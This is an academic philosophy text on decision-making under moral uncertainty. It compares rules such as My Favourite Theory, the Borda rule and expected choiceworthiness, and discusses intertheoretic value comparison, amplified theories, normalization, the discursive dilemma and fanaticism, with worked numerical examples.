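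Podgorski has a more technical argument against the Excluders. An honest angel who knows what is good gives Heloise a box and tells her that opening it will bring about something very good. She can tell from the noise inside that it contains either an azzip or a buzzip. On theory A, which happens to be true, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip −2. On theory B, the values are reversed. She has a credence of 0.5 in each theory, and therefore also in each creature being in the box. If we ignore her moral uncertainty and use the true values, opening the box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she should leave it closed, even though she knows that opening it would be good.

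Simple versions of expected choiceworthiness fail here too, because they also value opening the box at −0.5 on each theory. Podgorski proposes calculating the value on each theory using the probabilities Heloise would have if she were sure of that theory. If A is true, the box certainly contains an azzip, and if B is true, it certainly contains a buzzip. Opening it is then worth +1 on both theories. An Excluder cannot adopt this remedy because it uses her credences in the theories.

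Robinson replies that Excluders don't need it. Heloise is certain that the angel is honest, which is a fact about the angel, and this is enough to give opening the box a value of +1. The calculation that produced −0.5 left that information out. This answers the example, though the angel's honesty helps only because the angel has told her something about value. Robinson acknowledges that Excluders need a particular account of what makes uncertainty "relevant". So the argument against them makes their position harder to state without refuting it.

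### The official's credences

The official choosing among A = (12, 4, 4), B = (6, 6, 6) and C = (9, 3, 3) can now be morally uncertain as well. Suppose that everyone is entitled to 6, and that the official has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.35 in the entitlement theory. The remaining 0.25 is in a theory on which the worst-off person should be as well off as possible. Philosophers call this theory maximin too, although it concerns the worst-off person rather than the worst possible outcome. (The credences are only illustrative.)

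Utilitarianism ranks A first, B second and C third. The entitlement theory ranks B first, with A and C tied. Maximin ranks B first, A second and C third. The table gives each policy's Borda score on each theory, the credence-weighted total of those scores, and the credence that the policy is permissible.

| Policy | Utilitarianism (0.4) | Entitlement (0.35) | Maximin (0.25) | Weighted total | Credence that it is permissible |
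|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| C | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1.65 | 0 |

My Favourite Theory selects A because utilitarianism is the most credible theory. My Favourite Option and the Borda rule both select B. We can't apply expected choiceworthiness until we have numbers for how much is at stake according to each theory.

The problem of counting theories arises here too. If the official splits the 0.4 equally between two forms of utilitarianism that agree about these policies, the entitlement theory becomes the favourite and My Favourite Theory switches to B. The totals under the other two rules do not change, so those rules still select B.

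### Writing the rules as reasons structures

Dietrich and List's paper does not discuss moral uncertainty, but their framework can be extended to it by treating the chooser's credences as part of the context, just as the entitlements were. MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) similarly defines a decision-situation by the decision-maker, the time, the options, the moral theories under consideration and the decision-maker's credences in them. The function R now gives the appropriate options in each context instead of the permissible ones. Each of the four rules then has a simple reasons structure.

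| Rule | Relevant properties | Weighing |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | "permitted by the most credible theory" | having the property outweighs lacking it |
| My Favourite Option | "permissible with credence p" | higher p outweighs lower |
| Expected choiceworthiness | "the expected choiceworthiness is v" | higher v outweighs lower |
| Borda rule | "the weighted Borda score is s" | higher s outweighs lower |

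For the official, only policy A has the property in the first row. Under the Borda rule, {score 1.2} ▷ {score 0.45} ▷ {score −1.65}, so only B is appropriate. We can also represent an Excluder as someone who thinks that credences in moral theories are not relevant properties and do not affect which properties are relevant.

All four structures are universalist and have transitive weighing relations. They are also non-consequentialist in Dietrich and List's sense, because their relevant properties depend on the chooser's credences. This holds even if the chooser is divided only between consequentialist theories, such as utilitarianism and maximin.

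These structures explain rather little. On the first, A is appropriate because the most credible theory permits it, which leaves out what is good about A. An alternative structure for My Favourite Theory explains more. Its relevance function selects total-welfare properties when utilitarianism is the most credible theory, entitlement properties when the entitlement theory is, and the lowest welfare level when maximin is. The verdicts are the same, but the reason for choosing A is now its total welfare, and the official's credences only determine which considerations apply. Someone worried about fetishism should prefer this version, since the person it describes is moved by welfare or entitlements rather than by rightness as such. However, this version is relativist, and a single weighing relation is enough only because the three theories use different kinds of properties and so never disagree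 about how to rank the same two sets.

An option's Borda score also depends on which other options are available, even when no theory's ranking does. Suppose D = (15, 2, 2), with a total of 19, replaces C. Utilitarianism now ranks A first, D second and B third. The entitlement theory ranks A and D equally, below B, and maximin ranks D last.

| Policy | Utilitarianism (0.4) | Entitlement (0.35) | Maximin (0.25) | Weighted total |
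|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.85 |

The Borda rule now selects A, although none of the three theories permits either C or D, and none has changed its ranking of A and B. Removing D then leaves only A and B, which score −0.2 and 0.2, so the rule selects B again. These verdicts violate Richter's condition, so no ranking of the policies themselves can account for them, but the reasons structure can, because a Borda score is a relational property.

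My Favourite Option has the same weakness. In the judge's case, it selects the guilty verdict if a retrial is possible. If not, it selects acquittal, which then has a 0.65 chance of being permissible.

MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the Borda rule can change its recommendation when options are removed. Some voting methods would select B from A, B and D, because B beats each of the others by 0.6 to 0.4 in a direct comparison. But they reject every method that always selects such a winner, because becoming more confident in a theory can then sometimes lead to a choice that is worse according to that theory. That is a serious fault, but switching from B to A because of a policy that no theory recommends is also a serious fault.

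## Comparing how much is at stake across theories

Of the four rules for moral uncertainty, only expected choiceworthiness gave the official no answer. It requires us to compare the gap between two policies on one theory with the gap on another. Suppose the official has equal credence in utilitarianism and the entitlement theory, and everyone is entitled to 6. A is better than B by two units of total welfare on utilitarianism, and B is better than A by two satisfied entitlements on the entitlement theory. If a unit of welfare scores 1 and a satisfied entitlement scores 2.5, A leads by 2 on the first theory and B leads by 5 on the second. B then has the higher expected choiceworthiness, by 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. If a unit of welfare scores 4 instead, A leads by 8 on utilitarianism and has the higher expected choiceworthiness by 1.5.

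Utilitarianism has the same reasons structure under both scorings, so Dietrich and List's format isn't enough to apply the rule. We also need a measure of the gaps within each theory and an exchange rate between the two theories' gaps.

### Numbers from a weighing relation

A weighing relation sometimes provides a measure of how much is at stake within a theory. It does not if the theory has only one graded property and there is no uncertainty about the options' results. For example, the utilitarian relation ranks totals of 20, 18 and 15, but scoring them 100, 2 and 1 would preserve the same ranking. Utilitarians will say that the totals themselves measure how much is at stake, but that claim is not part of the relation.

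MacAskill and colleagues explain the size of a gap by how a theory ranks risky options, or lotteries. If getting B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C, then B lies halfway between A and C. A utilitarian who ranks lotteries by expected welfare treats a certain total of 18 as equal to a 0.6 chance of 20 and a 0.4 chance of 15. This puts 18 three-fifths of the way from 15 to 20, which rules out the scores 100, 2 and 1. The unit and the zero point remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

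With only a few yes-or-no properties, the relation that ranks sets of properties fixes their additive weights only within ranges. Suppose that saving a life (L) outweighs keeping a promise (P) and telling the truth (T) together, that P outweighs T, and that T outweighs nothing. Given separability, these comparisons determine the order of all eight sets of these properties. The weights 4, 2 and 1 for L, P and T fit that order, but so do 1,000, 2 and 1. More comparisons narrow the range. If L outweighs nine equally important promises but ten such promises outweigh L, then a life weighs between nine and ten times as much as a promise.

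Some separable relations have no additive weights at all. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved this in 1959 for rankings of events by probability, which have the same form. Their counterexample uses five items, here called a to e, and includes these comparisons:

- {a, c} ▷ {d}
- {a, d} ▷ {b, c}
- {c, d} ▷ {a, e}
- {b, e} ▷ {a, c, d}

None of the four comparisons follows from another by adding the same items to both sides, and a complete separable ranking can contain all four. But no additive weights can represent such a ranking. The comparisons would require the total weight on the left to exceed the total on the right, yet the totals must be equal because each letter appears equally often on both sides. With four items or fewer, every complete separable ranking has additive weights.

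Trade-offs between graded properties can fix much more. Suppose a theory gives extra importance to the welfare of the worse off, and its weighing relation includes these ties:

- {Ann 1, Bob 8} ≡ {Ann 2, Bob 4}
- {Ann 2, Bob 8} ≡ {Ann 4, Bob 4}
- {Ann 4, Bob 8} ≡ {Ann 8, Bob 4}

In each case, a rise in Ann's welfare exactly makes up for Bob's fall from 8 to 4, so her rises from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 must all have the same weight. We can score her four levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, or 10, 15, 20 and 25, as long as the steps are equal. This technique is called additive conjoint measurement, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey set out conditions for it in 1964. The properties must come in fine enough degrees for exact ties to exist, and steps measured against one change in Bob's welfare must agree with steps measured against another.

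Even these numbers may still not be the ones that expected choiceworthiness requires. All three ties also hold if we multiply Ann's welfare by Bob's and rank options by the product. Suppose Bob's level is 2 and Ann's is 1, 2 or 4. The additive scores rise as much from 1 to 2 as from 2 to 4, so a sure 2 for Ann would be as good as an even chance of 1 or 4. The products are 2, 4 and 8, so a theory that maximizes the expected product ranks the gamble higher, because it averages 5 and the sure option gives 4. The two theories therefore differ on how much is at stake, even though they rank options identically when there is no risk.

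Holistic relations provide less information for comparing stakes, because no property has a weight of its own. We can still assign a number to each whole set of properties, but without a ranking of lotteries, the numbers usually show only the order of the sets, not how far apart they are. Incomplete relations provide even less. Ashraf could not rank the destruction of Nineveh against a thousand deaths, so if we assigned a single number to each, we would impose a ranking he did not make.

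*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* proposes using a range of numbers for such cases, just as Chile's latitude is a range from 17 to 56 degrees south. Formally, a set of scoring functions represents the theory, and the theory is committed only to what all of them have in common. The paper doubts that a purely ordinal theory could be credible. Such a theory could rank donating $5,000 to a malaria charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it could not count the bombing as much worse than donating one dollar less.

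Ranges cause a new problem when someone is uncertain between two incomplete theories, because we have to decide which scoring function of one theory to pair with which function of the other. In the paper's example, each theory has two functions and a credence of 0.5. If we pair the functions one way, option A has expected values of 4.5 and 0, and option B has 1 and 2. Each option is best in one pair, so a permissive rule allows both. If we pair them the other way, A has 2.5 and 2, and B has 1.5 in both pairs, so only A is allowed. Often neither theory determines which way of pairing them is right.

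### A shared property as a common unit

Even precise numbers within each theory leave the exchange rate open. An obvious place to look for one is a property that both theories count. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, imagines Clara, who is sure that consequentialism is true and that pleasure is valuable in itself. She is unsure whether beauty is too. She has credence p in a theory that counts only pleasure, and 1 − p in one that counts both. Let a hedon be a unit of pleasure, and let an aestheton be the amount of beauty that the second theory treats as equal in value to a hedon. The expected value of an option O is then

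EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

Suppose p is 0.6, and Clara can produce either 10 hedons, or 7 hedons plus 10 aesthetons. (The numbers are not Tarsney's.) The first option is worth 10 and the second is worth 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 11, so she should choose the second, although the theory she finds more likely forbids it.

The calculation works because Clara has no doubts about pleasure. Tarsney stipulates that a hedon has the same value on both theories, and admits that this can fail. Clara might think that pleasure is the only good if there are objective moral truths, but that otherwise morality consists in pursuing whatever we value, including beauty. Both theories would still count pleasure, but she would have no obvious reason to think it mattered equally on both. In Dietrich and List's terms, the two theories' relevance functions can both include a property, and their weighing relations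 can agree about it completely, but this doesn't imply that the property matters equally on both theories.

A third theory that values two different goods can let us compare theories that each value only one of them. James Hudson described someone with a credence of 0.6 that only pleasure is good and 0.4 that only self-realization is. One act yields 10 units of pleasure and 2 of self-realization, and the other yields 9 and 30. Hudson argued that she can't weigh these, because she is certain that one of the two goods is worthless and so certain that they have no common measure. Tarsney would look for some credence, however small, in a theory that values both, and use its exchange rate. A rough rate would be enough here. If we ignore the small credence in the third theory, the second act has the higher expected value whenever a unit of self-realization is worth more than about 0.054 units of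 pleasure, since 0.4 × 28 × 0.054 roughly equals 0.6 × 1.

Connections of this kind can conflict. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with equal credence in three theories. The first values pleasure and knowledge at one to one, and the second values knowledge and beauty at one to one. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good had the same value on every theory that counts it, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that such a person needs some further belief to explain why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes people must have beliefs about how theories compare, which a sceptic denies. The objection is fair if Tarsney's method is meant to answer a sceptic. But Clara does have such a belief, so the method still gives a sensible answer in her case.

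Two theories can also value the same property but convert amounts of it into value differently. Suppose a utilitarian counts every year of life equally, while a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse off, values a life by the square root of its length. Annie and Betty are both 16, and saving either would give her nine more years. The theories agree that saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first. Andrew Sepielli once suggested that when two theories agree on the ratio between differences in value, as they do here, those differences should be treated as the same size in both theories. One unit of prioritarian value would then equal nine utilitarian years, since √25 − √16 = 1. But if Annie and Betty are 64, the same method makes one unit equal about 17 years, since √73 − √64 is about 0.54. Sepielli later gave up the proposal.

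Tarsney prefers to ask why a theory gives the weights it does. For example, Simone is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a theory that gives people below a threshold of welfare twice the weight of people above it. If the reason is that deprivation is bad over and above the lost welfare, the second theory adds weight for the worse off and agrees with utilitarianism about everyone else. If the reason is that people who already have enough can no longer demand equal concern from others, the theory instead subtracts weight from the better off. If there is no further reason, Tarsney suggests only "rough comparability", where a benefit to the worse off counts between 1 and 2 times as much as it does under utilitarianism.

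A range can be enough. Suppose Simone has equal credence in the two theories and can give either 10 units of welfare to someone above the threshold or a smaller benefit to someone below it.

| Benefit to the worse-off person | Lead of the 10 units on utilitarianism | Lead of the smaller benefit on the threshold theory | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | r | the 10 units |
| 7 | 3 | 2r | depends on whether r is above 1.5 |
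| 8 | 2 | 3r | the smaller benefit |

Some theories share a rule for risk instead of a good. David accepts absolute prohibitions, and holds that a prohibition applies when he is more than 50% confident that an act would violate it. He could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten people. David is 70% confident that Thomas is an innocent threat and, independently, 60% confident that it is wrong to kill innocent threats. On Tarsney's view, David should apply his threshold to the probability that both are true. That probability is 42%, so the prohibition doesn't apply, and David doesn't have to decide how bad a violation would be.

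Tarsney calls a group of theories that can be compared in some such way a "comparability class", and accepts that these classes may be few and small. Even a few small classes would be enough for his main conclusion, that the difficulty of comparing utilitarianism with Kant's ethics is no reason to ignore moral uncertainty in general.

### Carr, Aboodi and the fish

Jennifer Carr argues in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* that we can avoid the problem by leaving theories out. On her approach, people divide their credence among hypotheses about how choiceworthy the available options are. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains that these hypotheses get their meaning from one another. For example, an act might be acceptable but not praiseworthy, wrong but not evil, or monstrous. We stipulate how far apart these possibilities are when we set them out, so there is no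 exchange rate between them to discover.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that expected value is unproblematic once all the hypotheses use one unit, but asks how anyone could be justified in putting them in one unit. In one of his examples, Extani doesn't know whether to eat fish because he can't decide between W. D. Ross's ethics and Peter Singer's. Suppose Extani finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximizing one function, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends another. He can now think about the functions instead of the theories, but he still has no reason to believe that the two functions use the same unit.

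Another character, Inti, is unsure for a different reason. She has an intuition that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, but she suspects the intuition is a prejudice. She scores her options first assuming the intuition is sound, and then assuming it isn't. All her evidence suggests that the frustration of missing a meal she craves is equally bad either way, so she gives avoiding the fish the same score both times.

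| Inti's options | If the intuition is sound (0.5) | If it is not (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the fish | 1 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Avoid it | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Inti should therefore avoid the fish, but this result depends on the common unit. If we divide the second column by five, each column still ranks the options as before, but eating the fish now has an expected value of −0.1 and avoiding it −0.6. Inti, unlike Extani, has grounds for rejecting this rescaling, because it would make her frustration less bad on one hypothesis than on the other.

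Aboodi adds that Inti's comparison would be just as justified if she regarded her two columns as two moral theories. So the justification depends on how someone arrived at the hypotheses, not on whether they involve theories. This seems right, and it applies to reasons structures too. Someone who writes down two structures to express their own divided intuitions may know that a shared property matters equally in both, but someone who takes one structure from Ross's books and another from Singer's usually will not know this, even if the same property appears in each.

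### Amplified theories

The main objection to using a shared property as the unit is that a theory might give the property more or less weight in every case. MacAskill and colleagues call one theory an "amplified" version of another if all gaps in choiceworthiness have the same relative sizes on both theories but are larger on the first.

MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Sophie, who believes that everyone's welfare matters but that her family's and friends' matters more because of her relationships with them. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that relationships add nothing, so her family matters only as much as strangers do, a view they call Benthamite utilitarianism. Or she might conclude that she has a morally important relationship with every human being, so strangers matter as much as her family always did, which they call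 kinship utilitarianism. If she used to give strangers' welfare a weight of 1 and her family's a weight of 5, everyone's welfare now has a weight of 1 on the first view and 5 on the second. The two views imply the same verdict about every choice, including choices between lotteries.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the two versions of utilitarianism really are different. The versions disagree about why saving a life is good, since kinship utilitarianism gives an extra reason. They also make different feelings fitting. Sophie might reasonably feel disappointed on adopting the first version, and newly connected to strangers on adopting the kinship version. If she also has some credence in a non-consequentialist theory, she will side with utilitarianism more often if she accepts the kinship version.

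A reasons structure can record part of this difference, which is that the kinship view recognizes an extra reason. We could represent the Benthamite view with properties of total welfare, and the kinship view with additional properties about the welfare of the agent's relatives. But the weighing relation only orders sets of properties, so the structure would not show that the kinship view raises the stakes by a factor of five instead of two or fifty.

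If amplified theories are possible, "utilitarianism" refers to a family of theories, and choosing a unit becomes a question of how to divide credence among them. Suppose the official divides their credence in utilitarianism equally between a version on which A leads B by 2 and one on which A leads by 8. The average lead is 5, which balances B's lead of 5 on the entitlement theory. MacAskill and colleagues recommend assessing each version's credibility as we assess other moral claims, by intuitions about cases and by theoretical argument. They think we can dismiss, for example, a prioritarianism on which an extra year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country matters a million times as much as it does to a utilitarian.

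A theory that greatly amplifies the stakes is hard to dismiss, because expected value multiplies credence by stakes. A credence of 0.001 in a millionfold amplification would raise the average stakes about a thousandfold. MacAskill and colleagues discuss related cases in which one theory swamps another. In an example from Brian Hedden, an agent can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. If we equate a unit of total happiness with a unit of average happiness, maximizing expected value requires the agent to do so unless they are more than 99.9999999916% confident that only the average matters.

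In reply, MacAskill and colleagues cite the physicist Edward Teller's suggestion that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but nobody would infer that destroying the planet must be less bad than it seems. MacAskill and colleagues treat tiny probabilities of enormous stakes as a problem for decision theory in general. This is a reasonable defence of comparing theories, but it helps less with choosing a credence for each amplification, because there is no counterpart to the physicists' calculations.

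MacAskill and colleagues also offer an account of what makes such comparisons true, based on an analogy between choiceworthiness and mass. Some philosophers hold that an object's mass is a property of the object itself and does not consist only in relations such as being heavier than something else. On that view, a world in which everything had twice the mass would differ from ours. If choiceworthiness is likewise a property of options themselves, all theories share one scale, and an amplified theory places options further apart on it. This account requires belief in moral properties, which many philosophers reject, and those who accept it still have to find out where each theory places its options on the scale.

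### Normalization and equal say

Another approach ignores which properties theories count and adjusts their numbers by a formula. Ted Lockhart proposed that, in each choice, we should treat every theory's best available option as equally good and every theory's worst as equally bad. Suppose the official's credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the entitlement theory. On a scale from 0 to 1, utilitarianism gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the entitlement theory gives them 0, 1 and 0. Weighted by credence, B scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76 and A scores 0.6, so B wins. If we remove C, which neither theory permits, utilitarianism's score for B falls to 0, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. As Tarsney reports, these shifts between choices can lead someone to follow a course of action that is worse than an alternative on every theory they take seriously.

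Applying the formula to all conceivable options at once stops the comparison from depending on which options are available, but it can let a very improbable theory determine what someone may do. MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who is 99% confident in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1% confident in a theory on which every act is either permissible or absolutely wrong. If the two theories' worst options are treated as equally bad, a lie is as bad on the second theory as all that agony is on the first. This person may not lie to a murderer to save their family, even if their credence in the second theory is only one in a hundred million.

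MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance of each theory's scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A theory that puts nearly all acts at one of two extremes has a high variance for its range, so this method shrinks the gaps between its scores and reduces its influence. They argue that equal variance best captures giving each theory "equal say" in proportion to its credence. But to calculate a variance over all conceivable options, we first have to decide how much each kind of option counts.

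They recommend equal variance only as a way to decide when theories really are incomparable. They think any such formula fails as an account of how theories compare. For example, two forms of utilitarianism might differ only about whether animals count. Both give a world of 100 humans a value of 100. Adding 800 animals leaves the value at 100 on the first theory and raises it to 500 on the second. If we rescale the second theory so that its best world is also worth 100, the value of the 100 humans drops to 20. Someone who came to care about animals would therefore have to care less about people. Tarsney's method avoids this result because it holds the shared property fixed.

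The choice between equalizing theories and holding a property fixed therefore depends on what the person already believes. Giving the theories equal say discards something the person knows if they are sure that human welfare matters equally on both. If they have no view about how the theories compare, an equalizing formula discards nothing they know and at least avoids favouring either theory by accident.

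### Working back from decisions

We could also derive comparisons between theories from judgements about what to do, rather than the reverse. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that favours A and 0.9 in one that favours B, and we judge that A is the appropriate choice. If they should maximize expected choiceworthiness, then the gap between A and B must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. Jacob Ross suggested this approach, and Stefan Riedener has developed it into a form of constructivism, on which comparisons between theories result from ideally reasonable deliberation about what to do under moral uncertainty and don't hold independently of people who are morally uncertain.

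MacAskill and colleagues object that the explanation is backwards. Kate has a credence of 0.2 in Singer's view about giving to the very poor. It may seem appropriate for her to give, but only because we already think that failing to give would be a serious wrong if Singer is right. Tarsney similarly complains that the method gives us no understanding of why a particular exchange rate holds.

The objection counts against constructivism as an explanation, but the method can still be useful. If each theory already has its own scale, one firm judgement is enough to set the exchange rate for every other case. Suppose the official, with equal credence in the two theories, judges that a gain of five units of total welfare would exactly balance two more satisfied entitlements. A satisfied entitlement is then worth 2.5 units of welfare, and the official should choose B over A. Further judgements can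 test this rate, and if they conflict with it, the official has to revise something.

A second official with the same credences might judge that two units of welfare balance four entitlements. The rate is then 0.5, and this official should choose A. A constructivist has to say either that one of the two officials has deliberated badly or that no single rate is correct.

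## Combining theories by verdict, by ranking or by property

Someone unsure which of several moral theories is right can combine them at more than one level. My Favourite Option uses only the theories' verdicts. The Borda rule uses their rankings of the options, and expected choiceworthiness also uses how much better each theory rates one option than another. If each theory has a reasons structure, we can instead combine the theories' accounts of which properties matter and how much, then derive a verdict from the result.

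Combining theories at these different levels can give different results. Suppose option a would keep a promise (P), invade someone's privacy (Q) and save a historic building (R), while option b would do none of these. Three equally credible theories use a common unit, and each leaves out one of the properties. When a theory does count a property, the weight is 2 for P, −3 for Q and 2 for R.

| Theory | What matters | Total for a | Total for b | Better option |
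|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P and Q | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 | b |
| Second | Q and R | −3 + 2 = −1 | 0 | b |
| Third | P and R | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 | a |

Two of the three verdicts favour b, so My Favourite Option selects b. The Borda rule does too, because with only two options a ranking contains no more information than a verdict. (With more options the two can come apart, as they did for the judge who had to choose between a guilty verdict, a retrial and an acquittal.)

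But each property matters on two of the three theories. If we count every property that probably matters, a's total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, which favours a. The expected total, (−1 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2/3, also favours a.

We can also calculate the expected total by multiplying each weight by the credence that the property matters and adding the results, which again gives 2/3. The two calculations always agree when the theories have additive weights in a common unit, so in those cases maximizing expected choiceworthiness also combines theories property by property.

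### The discursive dilemma

Legal theorists found the same conflict in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The defendant wins if the judges vote on the conclusion, but loses if they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin 2018) explains that this "doctrinal paradox" comes from work by Kornhauser and Sager, and that the philosopher Philip Pettit generalized it to any group that can vote on either premises or conclusions. Pettit calls the general problem the "discursive dilemma". In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, he uses it to show that the ideal of deliberative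 democracy is ambiguous, because citizens who have debated the premises together could vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and let the results settle the conclusion.

In the example with options a and b, the premises are that P matters, that Q matters and that R matters, and each has a credence of 2/3. Given the weights, the three premises together imply that a is better, yet the credence that b is better is also 2/3. Mongin notes that the two methods give the same result when there is only one judge. They can still give different results for one morally uncertain person, because that person's credence is divided among theories as the court's votes are divided among judges.

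In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit say the dilemma illustrates a general theorem they proved in 2002. The theorem is that no procedure for combining people's judgements on connected propositions always gives consistent results while meeting a few minimal conditions. Roughly, the procedure has to accept any consistent judgements, give everyone equal influence and treat all propositions by the same rule. The theorem applies to yes-or-no judgements, so expected choiceworthiness avoids it by using numerical weights, which we often don't have.

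### What speaks for each level

Combining theories by verdict requires the least information. We can do it even if a theory is holistic, so that no property has a weight of its own, or if we cannot compare the stakes across theories. The example also provides an argument for using verdicts, because the person is certain that one of the three properties does not matter and so has no credence in the structure that counts all three.

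Counting properties by majority can have even worse results. Suppose an act would help a friend but would also break a promise, involve a lie and be unfair to a stranger. Three equally credible theories all give helping the friend a weight of 1, and each counts a different one of the three objections, with a weight of −2. The total is −1 on every theory, so all three forbid the act. But no single objection has a credence above 1/3, so the majority method excludes all of them, counts only the help to the friend and recommends the act. If we instead multiply each weight by the credence that the property matters, the total is 1 − 3 × 2/3 = −1, and the act is inappropriate. Anyone who combines theories by property should therefore use these expected weights.

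The property level suits people who doubt particular considerations more than whole theories. MacAskill and colleagues allow for this by letting a "theory" in their framework stand for a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Suppose someone has a credence of 2/3 that each of P, Q and R matters, as before, but the three doubts are independent. There are now eight possible combinations of relevant properties. Option a is better with a probability of 16/27 and b with a probability of 10/27, and they tie in the remaining case. My Favourite Option therefore switches from b to a, although the credence in each property and the expected total are both still 2/3.

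Combining theories by property also provides reasons for the choice. In politics, some people favour voting on premises because they think a state should be able to give public reasons for its decisions, which citizens can then contest. Similarly, someone who chooses option a by weighing properties can cite the promise and the building. If they had chosen option b by counting verdicts, they could say only that it is more likely to be right.

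Rankings carry more information than verdicts but less than properties and their weights. They let a person settle on an option that every theory ranks second, which is impossible with verdicts alone, but they do not measure how much is at stake.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, presents a problem for every rule that avoids comparing stakes across theories. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and are about to hear an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. You will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other. Under My Favourite Theory, you take the risky option whichever theory the argument supports. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will support it, so this plan has an expected value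 of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same holds if the second theory is true, yet always taking the safe option is worth 4 on both.

My Favourite Theory can commit you to a plan that is worse on every theory you take seriously. Showing this doesn't require comparing one theory's units with another's. Gustafsson, who once defended My Favourite Theory, now rejects it and shows that My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and the method of equalizing variance have the same fault. This seems the strongest reason to look for stakes that are comparable across theories, and to use verdicts or rankings only when there are none.

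### One theory or two

Two reasons structures can give the same verdicts for different reasons, as ordinary utilitarianism and its "Kantianized" version do. Suppose the official has a credence of 0.3 in ordinary utilitarianism, 0.25 in the Kantianized version and 0.45 in the entitlement theory, and everyone is entitled to 6. If we treat each reasons structure as a separate theory, the entitlement theory is the most credible and My Favourite Theory selects policy B. If we treat structures that give the same verdicts as one theory, utilitarianism has a combined credence of 0.55 and My Favourite Theory selects policy A.

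Gustafsson and Torpman count theories as one if you are sure you will never face a choice on which they differ, so the official should choose A. This criterion ignores the theories' explanations and their verdicts about cases outside your own life. Two theories that disagree only about how to treat dying patients could count as two theories for a doctor but one for a tax inspector.

The main objection to My Favourite Theory was that it can require a person to follow utilitarianism even when 98 versions of prioritarianism all forbid what utilitarianism recommends. Gustafsson still thinks this objection fails. If it is based on the idea that we should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which can lead people through a series of choices that leaves them worse off. If it is based on the idea that the 98 versions belong together, then there is a non-arbitrary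 way to group theories, and a defender of My Favourite Theory can use it. He adds that a theory with an arbitrary element, such as an exact degree of priority for the worse off, may deserve to be at a disadvantage.

The second part of this reply is fair, but we still need to find the right way to group theories. Representing theories by reasons structures suggests grouping those on which the same properties are relevant. The 98 versions of prioritarianism would then count as one theory, since they all weigh individual welfare levels and differ only in how they weigh them. Unfortunately, we can also represent utilitarianism with individual welfare levels, weighed by their sum, which would put it in the same group.

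Tarsney proposes grouping theories whose stakes we can compare, then maximizing expected choiceworthiness within the most credible group. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this does not help if the versions of prioritarianism cannot be compared with one another.

My Favourite Option gives the same result however we count structures with the same verdicts. Expected choiceworthiness requires us to count them separately if they differ in how much is at stake, as Benthamite and kinship utilitarianism do. It seems best to give each structure its own credence, because each is a different account of why acts are right. The problem of how to count structures is then a fault of My Favourite Theory, the only one of the four rules that depends on which single theory has the most credence.

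### Absolute prohibitions

A theory on which one property outweighs everything else can decide what a person should do even if they have very little credence in it. Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism". In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that would mildly harm someone. He has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99, and 0.01 in a theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If we represent this prohibition by giving a lie infinite disvalue, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity, so Doug should let the ten people die.

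Jacob Ross considered accepting this conclusion, or holding that it is irrational to have more than an infinitesimal credence in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. If Doug had no credence in absolute prohibitions, he would be certain that no evidence could ever change his mind, yet he would have reason to reconsider if all his intellectual peers came to accept them after long reflection. Accepting the conclusion makes the rule useless, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is absolutely wrong. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity.

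Their main reply is again that enormous stakes are a problem for decision theory in general. Such stakes also arise under uncertainty about facts, since there might be a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife.

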